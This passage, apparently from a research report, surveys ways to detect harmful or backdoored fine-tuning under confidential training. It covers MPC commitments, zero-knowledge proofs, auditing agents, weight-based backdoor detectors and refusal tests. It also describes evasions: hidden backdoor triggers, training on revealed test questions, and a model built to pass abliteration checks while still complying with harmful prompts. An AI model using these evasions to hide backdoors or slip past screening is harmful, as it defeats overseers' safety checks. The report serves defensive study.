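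Arc's advantage over Pedersen commitments would probably be smaller with LoRA, because most of the Pedersen method's overhead came from committing to the trained model's parameters, and a LoRA adapter has far fewer of them. Lycklama and colleagues also extrapolated the BERT results from shorter runs.

The more serious limitation is that the training times in the table are for semi-honest MPC, which does not stop a customer from cheating during training. MPC with malicious security protects against such cheating but takes longer. Lycklama and colleagues did not attempt to train BERT with malicious security over a long-distance connection because they considered it beyond the state of the art.

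### Proving a whole training run

If one party trains the model alone on readable data, there are no other computers to confirm the result, so Arc requires a proof of training. This is a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model came from running the agreed algorithm on the committed data. A hospital with its own hardware could use this to give a provider an adapter for a public base model. The hospital would train the adapter itself and send it with a proof that it used the dataset that passed the check.

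*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for this called Kaizen. After each training step, the prover commits to the updated model and proves both that the latest step is correct and that the proof for the earlier steps was valid, so each new proof covers the whole run so far. However many steps there are, the proof is 1.36 megabytes, and anyone can check it in 103 milliseconds.

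Producing the proof is much slower. In their 2024 preprint, Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image network with 10 million parameters, with 16 images per step. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), whose *zkLLMPoT* proves a finished model's test result rather than its training, put Kaizen's time at about 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per step, 150 steps would take more than 37 hours, for a network several hundred times smaller than a typical small chatbot. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note that the work must grow with the number of steps if the prover has to prove each one.

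VeriLoRA, which Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced as *zkLoRA*, avoids some of this work because LoRA leaves the base model unchanged. It proves that the prover correctly ran the model on a training example, calculated the gradients and updated the adapter, without revealing the weights or the data.

Most of this computation is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a matrix product is a sum. VeriLoRA proves these sums with the sumcheck protocol. The prover first claims a total. In each round, the verifier picks a random number, and the prover uses it to reduce the claim to one about a sum with half as many terms. After the last round, the verifier checks a single value, which is almost certainly wrong if the original total was wrong.

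Functions such as softmax are not simple sums and products, so VeriLoRA uses tables of valid inputs and outputs, each with 65,536 entries. The prover shows that every pair of values it used appears in the tables. Liao and colleagues put the chance that a false proof passes at no more than

(m × d + C) / |F| + ε,

where m is the number of sumcheck rounds, d is the highest degree of the polynomials in them, C is the number of table lookups, |F| is the size of the number system, about 2²⁵⁴, and ε is the chance of breaking the commitments. Even a trillion lookups would leave this chance negligible.

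They measured one training step on a single example, using six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On an 80-gigabyte graphics card, generating the proof took 122 to 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. At these speeds, proving three passes through 1,000 letters, one letter at a time, would take four to nine days, not counting the commitments. The prover could reuse its commitments to the base model, but not those to values that change from step to step.

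Newer measurements in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* help explain these times. A step on 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model took 327 seconds to prove. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the published breakdown implies about 250 seconds for 2,048 tokens but only about 38 for 64 tokens, so proofs would be much faster for a customer with short texts. Checking took 14 to 31 percent as long as proving, which would be at least 45 seconds for the slowest proof. That is far longer than Liao and colleagues' four seconds, and a provider that serves many customers should test the checking time before relying on either figure.

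VeriLoRA's published protocol proves the arithmetic of each training step but does not describe a proof that each example belongs to a dataset committed beforehand. Without that proof, a customer could train on harmful examples and still produce a valid proof of the training. The protocol also uses plain gradient descent, while many fine-tuning jobs use optimisers such as AdamW, which carry extra numbers from step to step. A service would have to add proofs of dataset membership and of the optimiser's calculations.

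The approach is even less suitable for a secret base model, because the prover needs the data and the model's weights in readable form, and neither party has both. The parties could produce the proof inside MPC, but MPC with malicious security would already give them the same assurance.

### Checking only some of the steps

An option that needs less computation is to record the training and recompute a random part of it later. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the provider hashes the model's intermediate values during training. The customer then picks parts of the run for a trusted execution environment to recompute. This is a sealed-off area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to tamper with. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), an auditor uses saved copies of the model to recompute randomly chosen training steps.

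Both systems protect customers from dishonest providers that skip steps or use the wrong settings. To catch dishonest customers, a service would have to reverse the roles, with the hospital training the model and an independent auditor recomputing some of the steps. *ReplayAudit* requires the auditor to see the training data used in those steps, which a hospital might not be allowed to show. A trusted execution environment could recompute the steps instead, if the hospital trusts the hardware's manufacturer.

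Random checks are good at catching a provider that cuts corners throughout a job but poor at catching a few harmful steps. If an auditor checks s out of N steps, and k of those N are false, the chance of picking at least one false step is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 10 checks in a run of 200 steps, the auditor has a 5 percent chance of picking a single false step and a 23 percent chance if there are five. An attacker could put ten harmful examples into one batch and train on it five times. To have a 90 percent chance of picking one of those five steps, the auditor would have to check more than a third of the run. Recomputing the steps between a saved copy and the chosen step improves the odds somewhat, but it also adds to the work.

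The scope of *ReplayAudit* explicitly excludes harmful data that the customer committed to from the start. No proof of training addresses that problem, because binding only ensures that the model was trained on the data that the classifier checked, so the proof will still be valid if the classifier missed ten harmful examples.

### Audits after harm comes to light

A commitment can still be useful when the data check has missed harmful examples. Suppose a provider uses data from several hospitals to train a classifier that sorts patients' messages, and months later the classifier starts marking urgent messages as routine. The hospitals could resubmit their data, and auditors could run a newer or larger harm classifier on it. The commitments prevent a hospital from removing suspicious examples before resubmitting without being detected.

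Arc can also trace a bad prediction to its source. One audit scores how much each training example contributed to the prediction. Another estimates which organisation's data was responsible by making the model unlearn each organisation's data in turn and checking whether the prediction changes. The second audit reveals less because it identifies only an organisation, not individual patients' records.

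Cerebro, an MPC platform from 2021, has more limited audits. According to *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (Liao, Li and Nadkarni, 2024), its users exchange commitments to their datasets before training, much as in Arc. But Lycklama and colleagues note that Cerebro's auditors can examine each party's dataset only individually, so they can miss problems that arise when the datasets are combined. The survey mentions a skin-cancer model that treated ruler marks as a sign of melanoma, because most of the photographs of malignant growths showed a ruler. If one hospital had supplied all the photographs of malignant growths, with rulers, and another had supplied all the benign ones, without rulers, neither dataset alone would have shown the pattern.

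Each audit may reveal something about the data, so it matters who can demand one. In Arc, only a person who has received a prediction can ask for an audit of it, and only with a test from the agreed list. This suits a loan applicant who wants to know why a bank's model turned them down, but not misuse of a chatbot, because the person who received the harmful answer often wanted it and has no reason to ask for an audit.

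A fine-tuning contract would therefore have to give someone else the right to demand an audit. If the provider could demand one whenever it liked, the hospital's secrecy would depend on the provider's restraint. A court or an independent body could instead require evidence of harm before ordering a test that reveals only a yes or no. If the answer justified it, a reviewer could then examine the data. The hospital would hand over the records and the random number used in its commitment, and the reviewer would recompute the commitment to confirm that the records are the originals.

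A guilty party may try to stop the audit by disconnecting or sending invalid messages. Many protocols with malicious security would detect this and stop without identifying who caused it, so the guilty party could block every audit without consequences. Disruption matters less during the data check, because the provider can refuse to train until the check succeeds. Arc therefore allows training to stop without identifying the party responsible, but requires its audits to identify any party that disrupts them.

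A protocol that can identify the culprit is slower, so Lycklama and colleagues first run a faster one that cannot. If that fails, the parties start again with the slower protocol, and the commitments guarantee that they use the same inputs. Only the computers that run the audit learn who was responsible, because protocols that prove it to everyone have prohibitive overhead. If a hospital and a provider ran the audit alone, each could blame the other, and a court could not tell who was lying. At least one of the computers should therefore belong to someone the court trusts.

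A party could also claim to have lost its data. A commitment does not help, because nobody can recover the data from it or use the cryptography to tell a real loss from a refusal to share the data. The contract could treat both as a failed audit and require customers to keep their data for a fixed period. It could also require an encrypted backup, with the key split between two independent organisations.

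A hospital might have a legitimate reason to delete data, for instance if a patient exercises a legal right to have their record erased. The hospital could then no longer pass an audit if it had made a single commitment to the whole dataset, but if it had committed to each record separately, it could still submit the others.

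## Screening a finished model that the provider can read

In VeilTune, the provider never sees the training examples but has the resulting adapter. It can give the tuned model any prompt and read every parameter that training changed. It also has the base model and knows the training settings, so it can measure the change exactly.

Training can damage the model by weakening its refusals, so that anyone who asks for help with a crime may get it. It can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret phrase, called the trigger. Backdoors are the more obvious worry in VeilTune, where the provider's own users may rely on the finished model.

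Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained small classifiers to detect inputs meant to hijack a language model. One classifier, trained on 546 clean examples and 25 poisoned ones, let through every hostile input that began with the trigger. It still classified about 96 percent of ordinary inputs correctly, so a provider that tested only accuracy would have missed the backdoor.

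### Questioning the model

Providers already test tuned models with standard safety questions. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions but no special training, as an agent to investigate tuned models. The agent could read training examples one at a time, get a summary of the whole dataset, ask the tuned and original models the same question, and write and run code. It could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either as written or adapted to test a suspicion. It chose its own steps and ended by giving a risk score from 0 to 10.

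Egler and colleagues audited each of eight adversarial models and five harmless ones 20 times with each set of tools. The agent flagged 56.2 percent of the audits of adversarial models when it had all the tools and used a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the audits of harmless models.

The table also gives the AUROC, which measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

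| What the agent could use | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All tools, including the training data | 56.2% | 0.811 |
| The training data only | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| The standard benchmark only | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions to both models only | 1.4% | 0.563 |

Only the last two rows apply to confidential fine-tuning, because the provider cannot show the agent the training data. The data made such a difference because some of the models misbehaved only when questioned in a particular way. The agent could work out how to question them from the training examples, but had to guess without them.

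These results probably understate what questioning can do. All eight adversarial models had already got past OpenAI's own checks, so the test left out cruder attacks. Egler and colleagues also did not try an agent that had every tool except access to the training data. Newer models are also better auditors. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, cites a test in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could inspect a model's weights and run it. Astra flagged 73 percent and Opus 56 percent of 114 models in which researchers had planted a backdoor by editing a few neurons. Of 103 unedited models, Astra flagged only one and Opus only two, but Astra gave no verdict on the other 102.

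The false-alarm rate of 1 percent comes from 100 audits of the same five harmless models, so it is weak evidence of how the agent would treat other harmless models. Some of the high scores for harmless models were also partly justified. Training on the Alpaca instructions can weaken refusals, and a model tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. A provider might therefore use such a result to warn the customer rather than to accuse them of misuse.

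To question a classifier, a screener feeds it inputs and counts the wrong verdicts. Lelle added 41 opening phrases to hostile inputs and measured how often each phrase changed the verdict. The test flags a backdoor if one phrase changes the verdict far more often than the rest, or if many phrases each change it some of the time. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the test perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it still caught 83 to 87 percent of poisoned adapters without a false alarm. The same threshold also worked on a larger Qwen model and a small Llama model, although Lelle had only one clean adapter for each of those tests.

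### Comparing its answers with the base model's

A language model generates each word of an answer from a list of probabilities for every possible word, but the answer shows only the words selected. Training can shift these probabilities a lot without changing the answer. Suppose the base model gives a wrong web address a probability of 0.01 percent and the tuned model gives it 2 percent. Both will almost always write the correct address, even though the tuned model is 200 times more likely to write the wrong one.

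Bulut used this to look for backdoors in a small code-writing model, Gemma 3 270M. With the trigger in the prompt, the backdoored versions wrote code that sent its web requests to a different address. The comparison, which did not use the trigger, worked as follows:

1. The base model and the tuned model each read six ordinary coding tasks together with the correct answers. Neither had to write anything.
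2. At each position in an answer, a script recorded the words that the tuned model considered at least twice as likely as the base model did.
3. The script kept the changes that appeared in at least three of the six tasks and listed them on a page.
4. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, read the page along with a short brief that described what the tuning was supposed to change. It then decided whether the tuned model did anything else that could threaten security.

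Astra flagged 41 of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters and 1 of 48 clean ones. A simple script that applied a threshold to the first item on the page flagged 25 of the backdoored adapters and none of the clean ones. The method worked without the trigger because training on the poisoned examples had made the wrong address slightly more likely even in ordinary tasks.

In VeilTune, the provider can supply both the tasks and the brief, because it knows what its own adapter is for. A dishonest customer who supplied the brief could describe the harmful change as intended. The tasks must also resemble those in which the backdoor acts, as they did here. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about the comparison and tried to keep the probabilities steady.

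Some methods compare the two models' internal states instead. In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) runs both models on a set of prompts, filters out differences of style and measures what remains. Parekh reports an AUROC of 1.000 when only 1 percent of the training examples were poisoned. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models trained to comply with harmful requests and got AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.73. They were promoting their own method and had to adapt Parekh's to their tests, so its true performance may be somewhere between the two results. The gap is still a good reason for a provider to test any detector on its own models before relying on it.

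### Reading the weight change without running the model

Examining the weights could reveal a backdoor even when nobody can guess its trigger, because the trigger still has to be stored somewhere in them. Three studies from 2026 tested this on LoRA adapters, with very different results.

In February, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, measured the shape of the weight change. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, and a LoRA update of rank r has at most r of them. A backdoor links one trigger to one response, so Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected a single pattern to dominate the update. For each of the four weight matrices in an attention layer, they calculated five statistics:

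- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm, which measures the overall size of the update and is the square root of σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²
- the concentration, σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)
- the entropy, −Σ πⱼ ln πⱼ, where πⱼ is the share of σⱼ in the total, which is low when a few patterns dominate
- the kurtosis of the matrix's entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme and the rest are close to the average.

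For example, two rank-4 updates can both have singular values that add up to 20, even though four patterns are equally strong in one and a single pattern dominates the other.

| Statistic | Singular values 5, 5, 5, 5 | Singular values 17, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 5 | 17 |
| Frobenius norm | 10 | 17.1 |
| Concentration | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Entropy | 1.39 | 0.59 |

The kurtosis depends on the individual entries, so the singular values alone do not determine it.

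Five statistics for each of four matrices give 20 numbers per adapter. For each of three base models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each classifier then correctly sorted all 100 new adapters, 50 clean and 50 poisoned. The new poisoned adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training ones, so the test does not show how well the classifiers would detect an unfamiliar backdoor.

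Lelle found in May that the size of the updates distinguished the poisoned adapters in this study from the clean ones. The adapters changed 196 matrices in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Lelle calculated the Frobenius norm of each update, adjusted it for the matrix's dimensions and measured how much these norms varied within an adapter. They varied more in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones.

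Four clean adapters are too few to set a threshold. Lelle's scored highest of the four, and a fifth clean adapter of the same kind would have a one in five chance of scoring even higher and raising a false alarm.

The threshold, which Lelle had set on adapters of rank 16, did not carry over to other ranks either. It caught no poisoned adapters of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the AUROC fell to about 0.65, because the random numbers at the start of training affected the norms more than the poison did. A different norm statistic separated the clean adapters from the poisoned ones perfectly on a small Llama model, but this could be chance. There were only three adapters of each kind, so a meaningless statistic would separate them one time in ten, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from.

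In November, Bulut also tried to find the backdoors from the weights alone. A script listed the words that the weight change affected most, and Astra read the list in the same way as the page from the comparison of outputs. The method flagged none of the 48 backdoored adapters and none of the 48 clean ones. But when training had changed all the layers' weights directly instead of adding an adapter, it found 40 of 47 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones.

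| Study | What it reads | What the adapters change | Adapters in the main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Size and shape of the update | Attention | 50 clean and 50 poisoned for each of three models | No mistakes |
| Lelle | Variation in the size of the updates | Attention and feed-forward parts | 4 clean and 30 poisoned | Perfect on Qwen 1.5B, but close to guessing at 7 billion parameters |
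| Bulut | Words that the update affects | Attention | 48 clean and 48 poisoned | No backdoors found |

Much of the disagreement comes from where each study looked. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which carries information from one word to another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Half of Bulut's page describes the last feed-forward part, which these adapters did not change, so that half was empty. The other half listed the telltale word for only seven of the 48 backdoored adapters, and Astra did not act on it. The page also leaves out the size and shape of the update, which the two earlier studies used as evidence. Bulut therefore concludes only that this page does not work for these adapters.

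The two earlier studies also partly contradict each other. Size was the weakest clue for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues but the best for Lelle, who found most measures of concentration close to useless. Entropy in the feed-forward parts still did fairly well in Lelle's test, with an AUROC of 0.92. The choice of clean adapters may explain the disagreement. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained theirs on eight different datasets, which probably produce updates of different sizes. Lelle trained every adapter on the same task for the same number of steps, so a difference in size of 1 or 2 percent stood out.

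A provider can detect backdoored adapters more easily than a website that hosts strangers' adapters, because it sets the rank, the layers and the number of steps, and can train hundreds of clean and poisoned adapters with the same settings. This makes a detector like that of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues feasible, although the provider would have to rebuild it for each base model, and it might miss kinds of backdoor that the provider had not anticipated.

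### Lost refusals leave a different mark

A detector that finds backdoors may be useless for finding lost refusals. The best evidence comes from Bao and colleagues, who designed a method called TRACE to detect training on harmful compliance, meaning examples in which the model goes along with harmful requests. They trained reference models of three kinds: on harmful compliance, on refusals and on ordinary tasks. They then averaged the weight changes into one harmful reference, μ_C, and one harmless reference, μ_N. For an unknown model, TRACE finds the mixture

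γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

that comes closest to its weight change, where neither coefficient may be negative. The score is γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N). If the best fit is 0.3 of the harmful reference and 0.9 of the harmless one, the score is 0.25. This does not mean that a quarter of the training examples were harmful, but the score does rise steadily with their share.

TRACE achieved an average AUROC of between 0.91 and 1.00 in four sets of tests on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one set, each pair of models had trained on the same harmful requests, one with compliant answers and the other with refusals. TRACE separated them with an AUROC of 0.99, so it responds to what the model learned to do and not merely to the topic. Four to eight reference models of each kind gave almost the same results as 16, so a provider needs only a few to set it up.

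On backdoored models, TRACE scored 0.23, far worse than guessing, because the backdoored models usually looked safer than the clean ones. When Bao and colleagues added backdoored models to the references, the score rose to 0.72. PEFTGuard, an earlier detector of backdoored adapters, likewise did poorly on harmful compliance, scoring between 0.15 and 0.43. The size of the weight change, which had worked so well for Lelle on one model, scored only 0.64 to 0.74. A provider worried about both backdoors and harmful compliance needs two detectors, or one that has been given examples of both.

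Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, found an even more severe failure in a classifier trained on adapters made by one training method. The classifier identified harmful adapters made by that method perfectly, but it rated every adapter made by another method as healthier than any made by the first, an AUROC of 0.00. This matters less to a provider that trains every adapter in the same way, and the second group of adapters had ruined the model's ability to write anyway.

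TRACE may also miss models whose refusals were weakened by accident. Cao and colleagues found that training on ordinary instructions can do this. Such a model would probably get a low score, because its training resembles that of the harmless reference, which includes models trained on ordinary conversations. The provider can find this damage by asking the model harmful questions directly, since nobody has tried to hide it.

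Another approach is to check directly whether the model's refusals have been removed. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tested 57 public models modified to remove their refusals, mostly by editing the weights directly, and 37 models with harmless changes. Hurtado used two measures. The first is the gap between the model's internal states on harmful and harmless prompts, along the direction associated with refusal. Dividing this gap by the base model's gives a ratio near 1 if the refusals are intact and near 0 if they are gone. The second is the degree to which a single pattern dominates the weight change.

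Together the two measures missed four of the 57 altered models and raised false alarms on 11 to 14 percent of the harmless ones. The weight measure isn't enough alone, because it detects a concentrated change whether that change removes refusals or restores them. It still gave the highest possible reading after Hurtado trained refusals back into an altered model. Every LoRA update is made of a small number of patterns, so this measure would probably raise many false alarms in a LoRA service. The refusal gap looks more useful there, though it caught only 63 percent of the altered models by itself.

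Hurtado also trained a model that passed both measures and still answered all 20 harmful test prompts. This required control over the training procedure, which a fine-tuning customer does not have. Another trick, which needs no training, was to name as the reference a model that had already lost its refusals, so that nothing seemed to have changed. A provider can avoid this by using its own copy of the base model as the reference.

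### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that one job in 1,000 is bad, and that a provider screens 48,000 jobs with a check as good as Bulut's comparison of outputs. Of the 48 bad jobs, it flags 41. Of the 47,952 good jobs, it flags one in 48, which is 999. The provider then has 1,040 alarms, and

41 / 1,040 ≈ 0.04,

so only about 4 percent of them are real. For the standard benchmark in the study by Egler and colleagues, with 19.4 percent detection and 1 percent false alarms, the figure is about 2 percent.

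One false alarm among 48 adapters also gives only a very rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.05 to 11 percent, which would put the share of alarms that are real anywhere from 62 percent to less than 1 percent. Even the perfect result of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues is uncertain, because a detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of clean adapters has about an 8 percent chance of flagging none of 50.

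For at least half of the alarms to be real, the check could wrongly flag no more than about one clean job in 1,170. To show with 95 percent confidence that a check is that accurate, the provider would have to run it on about 3,500 clean adapters without a false alarm. None of these studies used close to that many.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the provider ran another test with the same error rates on the 1,040 flagged jobs, 35 bad jobs and about 21 good ones would still be flagged, so more than 60 percent of the alarms would be real. But 13 of the 48 bad jobs would get through instead of seven. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since an adapter that looks odd on one test may well look odd on another. Combining a test of the weights with a test of the model's answers should reduce the overlap. A second check need not be expensive.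 An audit by Egler and colleagues' agent, which used the training data and questioned the models, cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120.

Because so many alarms would be false, the provider should respond to an alarm by running more tests or talking to the customer before rejecting the model. Hurtado likewise intends a flag to prompt a review.

### Watching the model in use

If a bad model passes every test, the provider can still detect it by monitoring its use. Unlike all the earlier checks, monitoring doesn't require anyone to guess a backdoor's trigger. An attacker must send the trigger to the model to use the backdoor, and the provider can see that input.

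*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the changes in a model's weights to monitor it while it runs. The method finds the strongest patterns in the difference between the tuned model's weights and the base model's, which tend to reflect newly learned behaviour, and checks for inputs that activate them. It needs no training data, so it suits a provider that never had access to the data.

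The provider can monitor a model only if it runs the model and can read either the prompts and answers or the internal states. In VeilTune, the provider loses that ability if it gives hospitals the adapter to run on their own computers, or if users encrypt their prompts. The customers who most want confidential fine-tuning are the least likely to accept monitoring.

Repetition works in the provider's favour. If a monitor catches only 30 percent of harmful exchanges, independently of each other, the chance of catching at least one in ten is

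1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

But repetition also multiplies false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 10,000 would flag 100 a day in a service that handles a million. If the monitor reads exchanges only afterwards, the attacker will receive some harmful answers before the provider withdraws the model. Egler and colleagues aimed to stop bad models before deployment and left monitoring to future work, so they did not measure how much monitoring would add to an audit.

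### What a readable adapter reveals about the data

An adapter that reveals harmful training can also reveal other facts about the data. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters on data selected by an attribute, such as facial features in photographs of celebrities or the emotion expressed in a text. A simple classifier could then predict the attribute from the adapters' weights, with varying success. If a hospital trained an adapter on its notes, a similar classifier might reveal whether they came mostly from a cancer ward.

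Running the model reveals more. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that an AI agent can tell what a narrow fine-tuning job was about from differences in the model's internal states. Bulut's comparison of outputs would reveal similar information about a hospital's adapter. The words that training made more likely might include the names of drugs, and perhaps of doctors who appear in many of the notes.

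These methods recover the general character of the data, which is far less than the records themselves but may still be more than the hospital agreed to disclose. The provider could reduce this exposure by having software run the tests and show its staff only the verdict, without the list of words. But the hospital would then have to trust the provider to do so, and the encryption was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

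How much the check reduces privacy depends on who would otherwise hold the adapter. In VeilTune, the provider receives the adapter anyway, as the product it wanted, so screening adds little to what it could learn. In a design like Zama's, the customer keeps the adapter and would have to give up some secrecy just so the provider could run the check.

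## Testing a finished model that the provider cannot read

A provider can measure how well a tuned model refuses harmful requests without reading the adapter. If the parties hold the model in shares, they can run the test in MPC and reveal only the score. If the customer holds the adapter, as in Zama's design, the customer can run the test alone and prove the result.

### Scoring a refusal in MPC

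*Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) proposed testing models in MPC before a sale. The buyer keeps the test secret, so the seller cannot train the model on it, and the seller keeps the model secret, so the buyer cannot design a test to make it fail.

A fine-tuning service could do the same. In a version of VeilTune for chatbots, the parties could test the adapter before they open it to the provider:

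1. The provider writes 300 harmful questions, adds a fixed refusal to each, and splits the texts into shares.
2. The parties run each text through the model once.
3. At each position in the refusal, they take the probability that the model gave to the next token, and they add up the logarithms.
4. They average the results over all the questions, compare the average with a limit, and open the verdict or the average itself.

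For a question x and a refusal made up of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, the score is

v = −Σ ln p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

This is the loss that training normally minimizes, and a low value means the refusal is likely. Suppose a refusal has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The whole refusal then has a probability of 0.684 and a loss of 0.38. If fine-tuning lowers the first probability to 0.05, the loss rises to 3.27.

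With this test, a hospital could ask to leave the adapter in shares permanently if it worries about what a readable adapter would reveal. In Rho and colleagues' design, the score would be encrypted under the customer's key, so the customer would have to decrypt it and prove in zero knowledge that it reported the right number.

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) measured tests of this kind with both the model and the questions kept secret. Testing Llama-2-7B took 12.3 seconds and about 39 GB of traffic for each 100-token text. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) timed a newer method on LLaMA-7B with public weights. That setup is similar to LoRA on a public base model, where only the small adapter is secret.

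| Length of text | Time for one pass | Random data used up |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 5.6 seconds | 69 GB |
| 32 tokens | 6.5 seconds | 90 GB |
| 64 tokens | 8.9 seconds | 134 GB |

Running 300 questions of 64 tokens each would take about 45 minutes, plus 25 minutes to prepare about 40 terabytes of random data. It would take longer if the parties were far apart. Ma and colleagues estimate that a long-distance connection would make a pass through BERT-base, a much smaller model, almost nine times slower.

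Both systems assume semi-honest parties. *Turning Lemons into Peaches* recommends malicious security where possible, which would add to these times.

### Why generating answers takes so much longer

A model can process a fixed text in one pass because it has all the tokens from the start. When it generates text, it must produce each token before starting the next, so a 200-token answer takes about 200 passes.

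Passes over only a few tokens are inefficient in MPC. In *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2025) found that a pass over 16 tokens took only 1.5 times as long as a pass over one. The parties spend much of the time waiting for each other's messages, and they exchange the same number of rounds of messages for one token as for 16. The system also uses homomorphic encryption for matrix multiplication. Each ciphertext can hold 8,192 numbers, but a single token in FLAN-T5-XL, one of the models, uses only 2,048.

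If the same ratio held for Ma and colleagues' system, a pass over one token would take about 3.7 seconds and a 200-token answer about 12 minutes. Writing 300 answers would take 62 hours, compared with 45 minutes for scoring 300 fixed refusals. This estimate is rough because it combines two different systems.

Li and colleagues made generation 2.1 to 6.0 times faster by having a small public model draft several tokens, which the secret model then checks in one pass. A provider could use the base model for the drafts, since its tokens would often match the tuned model's. Even at those speeds, the 300 answers would take 10 to 30 hours. Whoever drafts the tokens also learns the answers.

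Someone must then judge any answer that isn't a fixed refusal. If the provider reads these answers, it may learn more about the hospital's notes than the hospital agreed to reveal. If nobody may read them, the parties have to run a second model in MPC to judge them.

### Testing in sealed hardware

The parties can avoid most of this slowness if they trust a chip manufacturer. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark. They ran the test inside a trusted execution environment on an NVIDIA H100. Each party checked a signed hash of the software before uploading anything. Only overall results left the machine, so the evaluators did not see the weights and Google did not see the questions.

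Trask and colleagues put the overhead at less than 5 percent. Rajore and colleagues had earlier measured a pass that took 12.3 seconds in MPC and 0.05 seconds in such an environment. At that speed, the provider could have the model write thousands of answers and have a second model judge them.

The secrecy fails if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together, or if the manufacturer's keys leak. A hospital that accepts this risk could also let the provider run the data check and the training in sealed hardware, and would then have little need for MPC.

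### A score that the customer proves

In October 2026, Liang and colleagues published zkLLMPoT, a protocol for proving the test score of a secret model. Unlike a proof of the training run, it covers only the finished model, so its cost does not depend on how long the training took. They describe a trainer and an auditor, who would be the customer and the provider in a fine-tuning service:

1. The auditor fixes the objective, such as the loss on refusals, and the range of scores it will accept. The trainer turns the objective and the model's architecture into a fixed list of calculations.
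2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test sequences.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and commits to the score and the intermediate results.
5. The trainer proves the calculation layer by layer, starting from the score. For each layer, the sumcheck protocol turns a claim about the output into one claim about the input and another about the weights.
6. The auditor checks that the claims fit together, that they agree with the test sequences and the committed weights, and that the score is in the accepted range.

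If the auditor revealed the sequences before the customer committed to the weights, a dishonest customer could train the model further on those 300 refusals. The proof would be valid and the score excellent, but the model might still comply with other harmful questions. After committing, the customer cannot change the weights. It can still train the model on refusals in general beforehand, but that makes the model safer unless the training works only on questions that look like a test.

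The customer knows the questions after the test, so the provider needs new ones for the next model, even if that model belongs to another customer. With secure multi-party computation (MPC), the questions can stay secret, so the provider can reuse them.

Liang and colleagues report that proving the score on one 512-token sequence takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds at 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. They timed the main operations separately on synthetic numbers and added up the results, rather than timing a complete proof. Committing to the weights takes another two to four minutes for the smaller models and about half an hour at 13 billion parameters, but the customer does this only once per model.

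For 300 separate sequences at 13 billion parameters, the proofs would take

300 × 131 seconds = 39,300 seconds,

or about 11 hours. Putting several questions into one sequence would save time, but the model would then see the earlier refusals and be more likely to refuse again. Shorter sequences would be a better way to save time, because few questions and refusals need 512 tokens. In the smaller models, more than half of the proving time went into softmax, where the work grows with the square of the length.

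Eleven hours is short compared with the time encrypted training takes. At the speed Frery and colleagues measured on a laptop, Zama's protocol would train a much smaller model on only about 180 tokens in that time.

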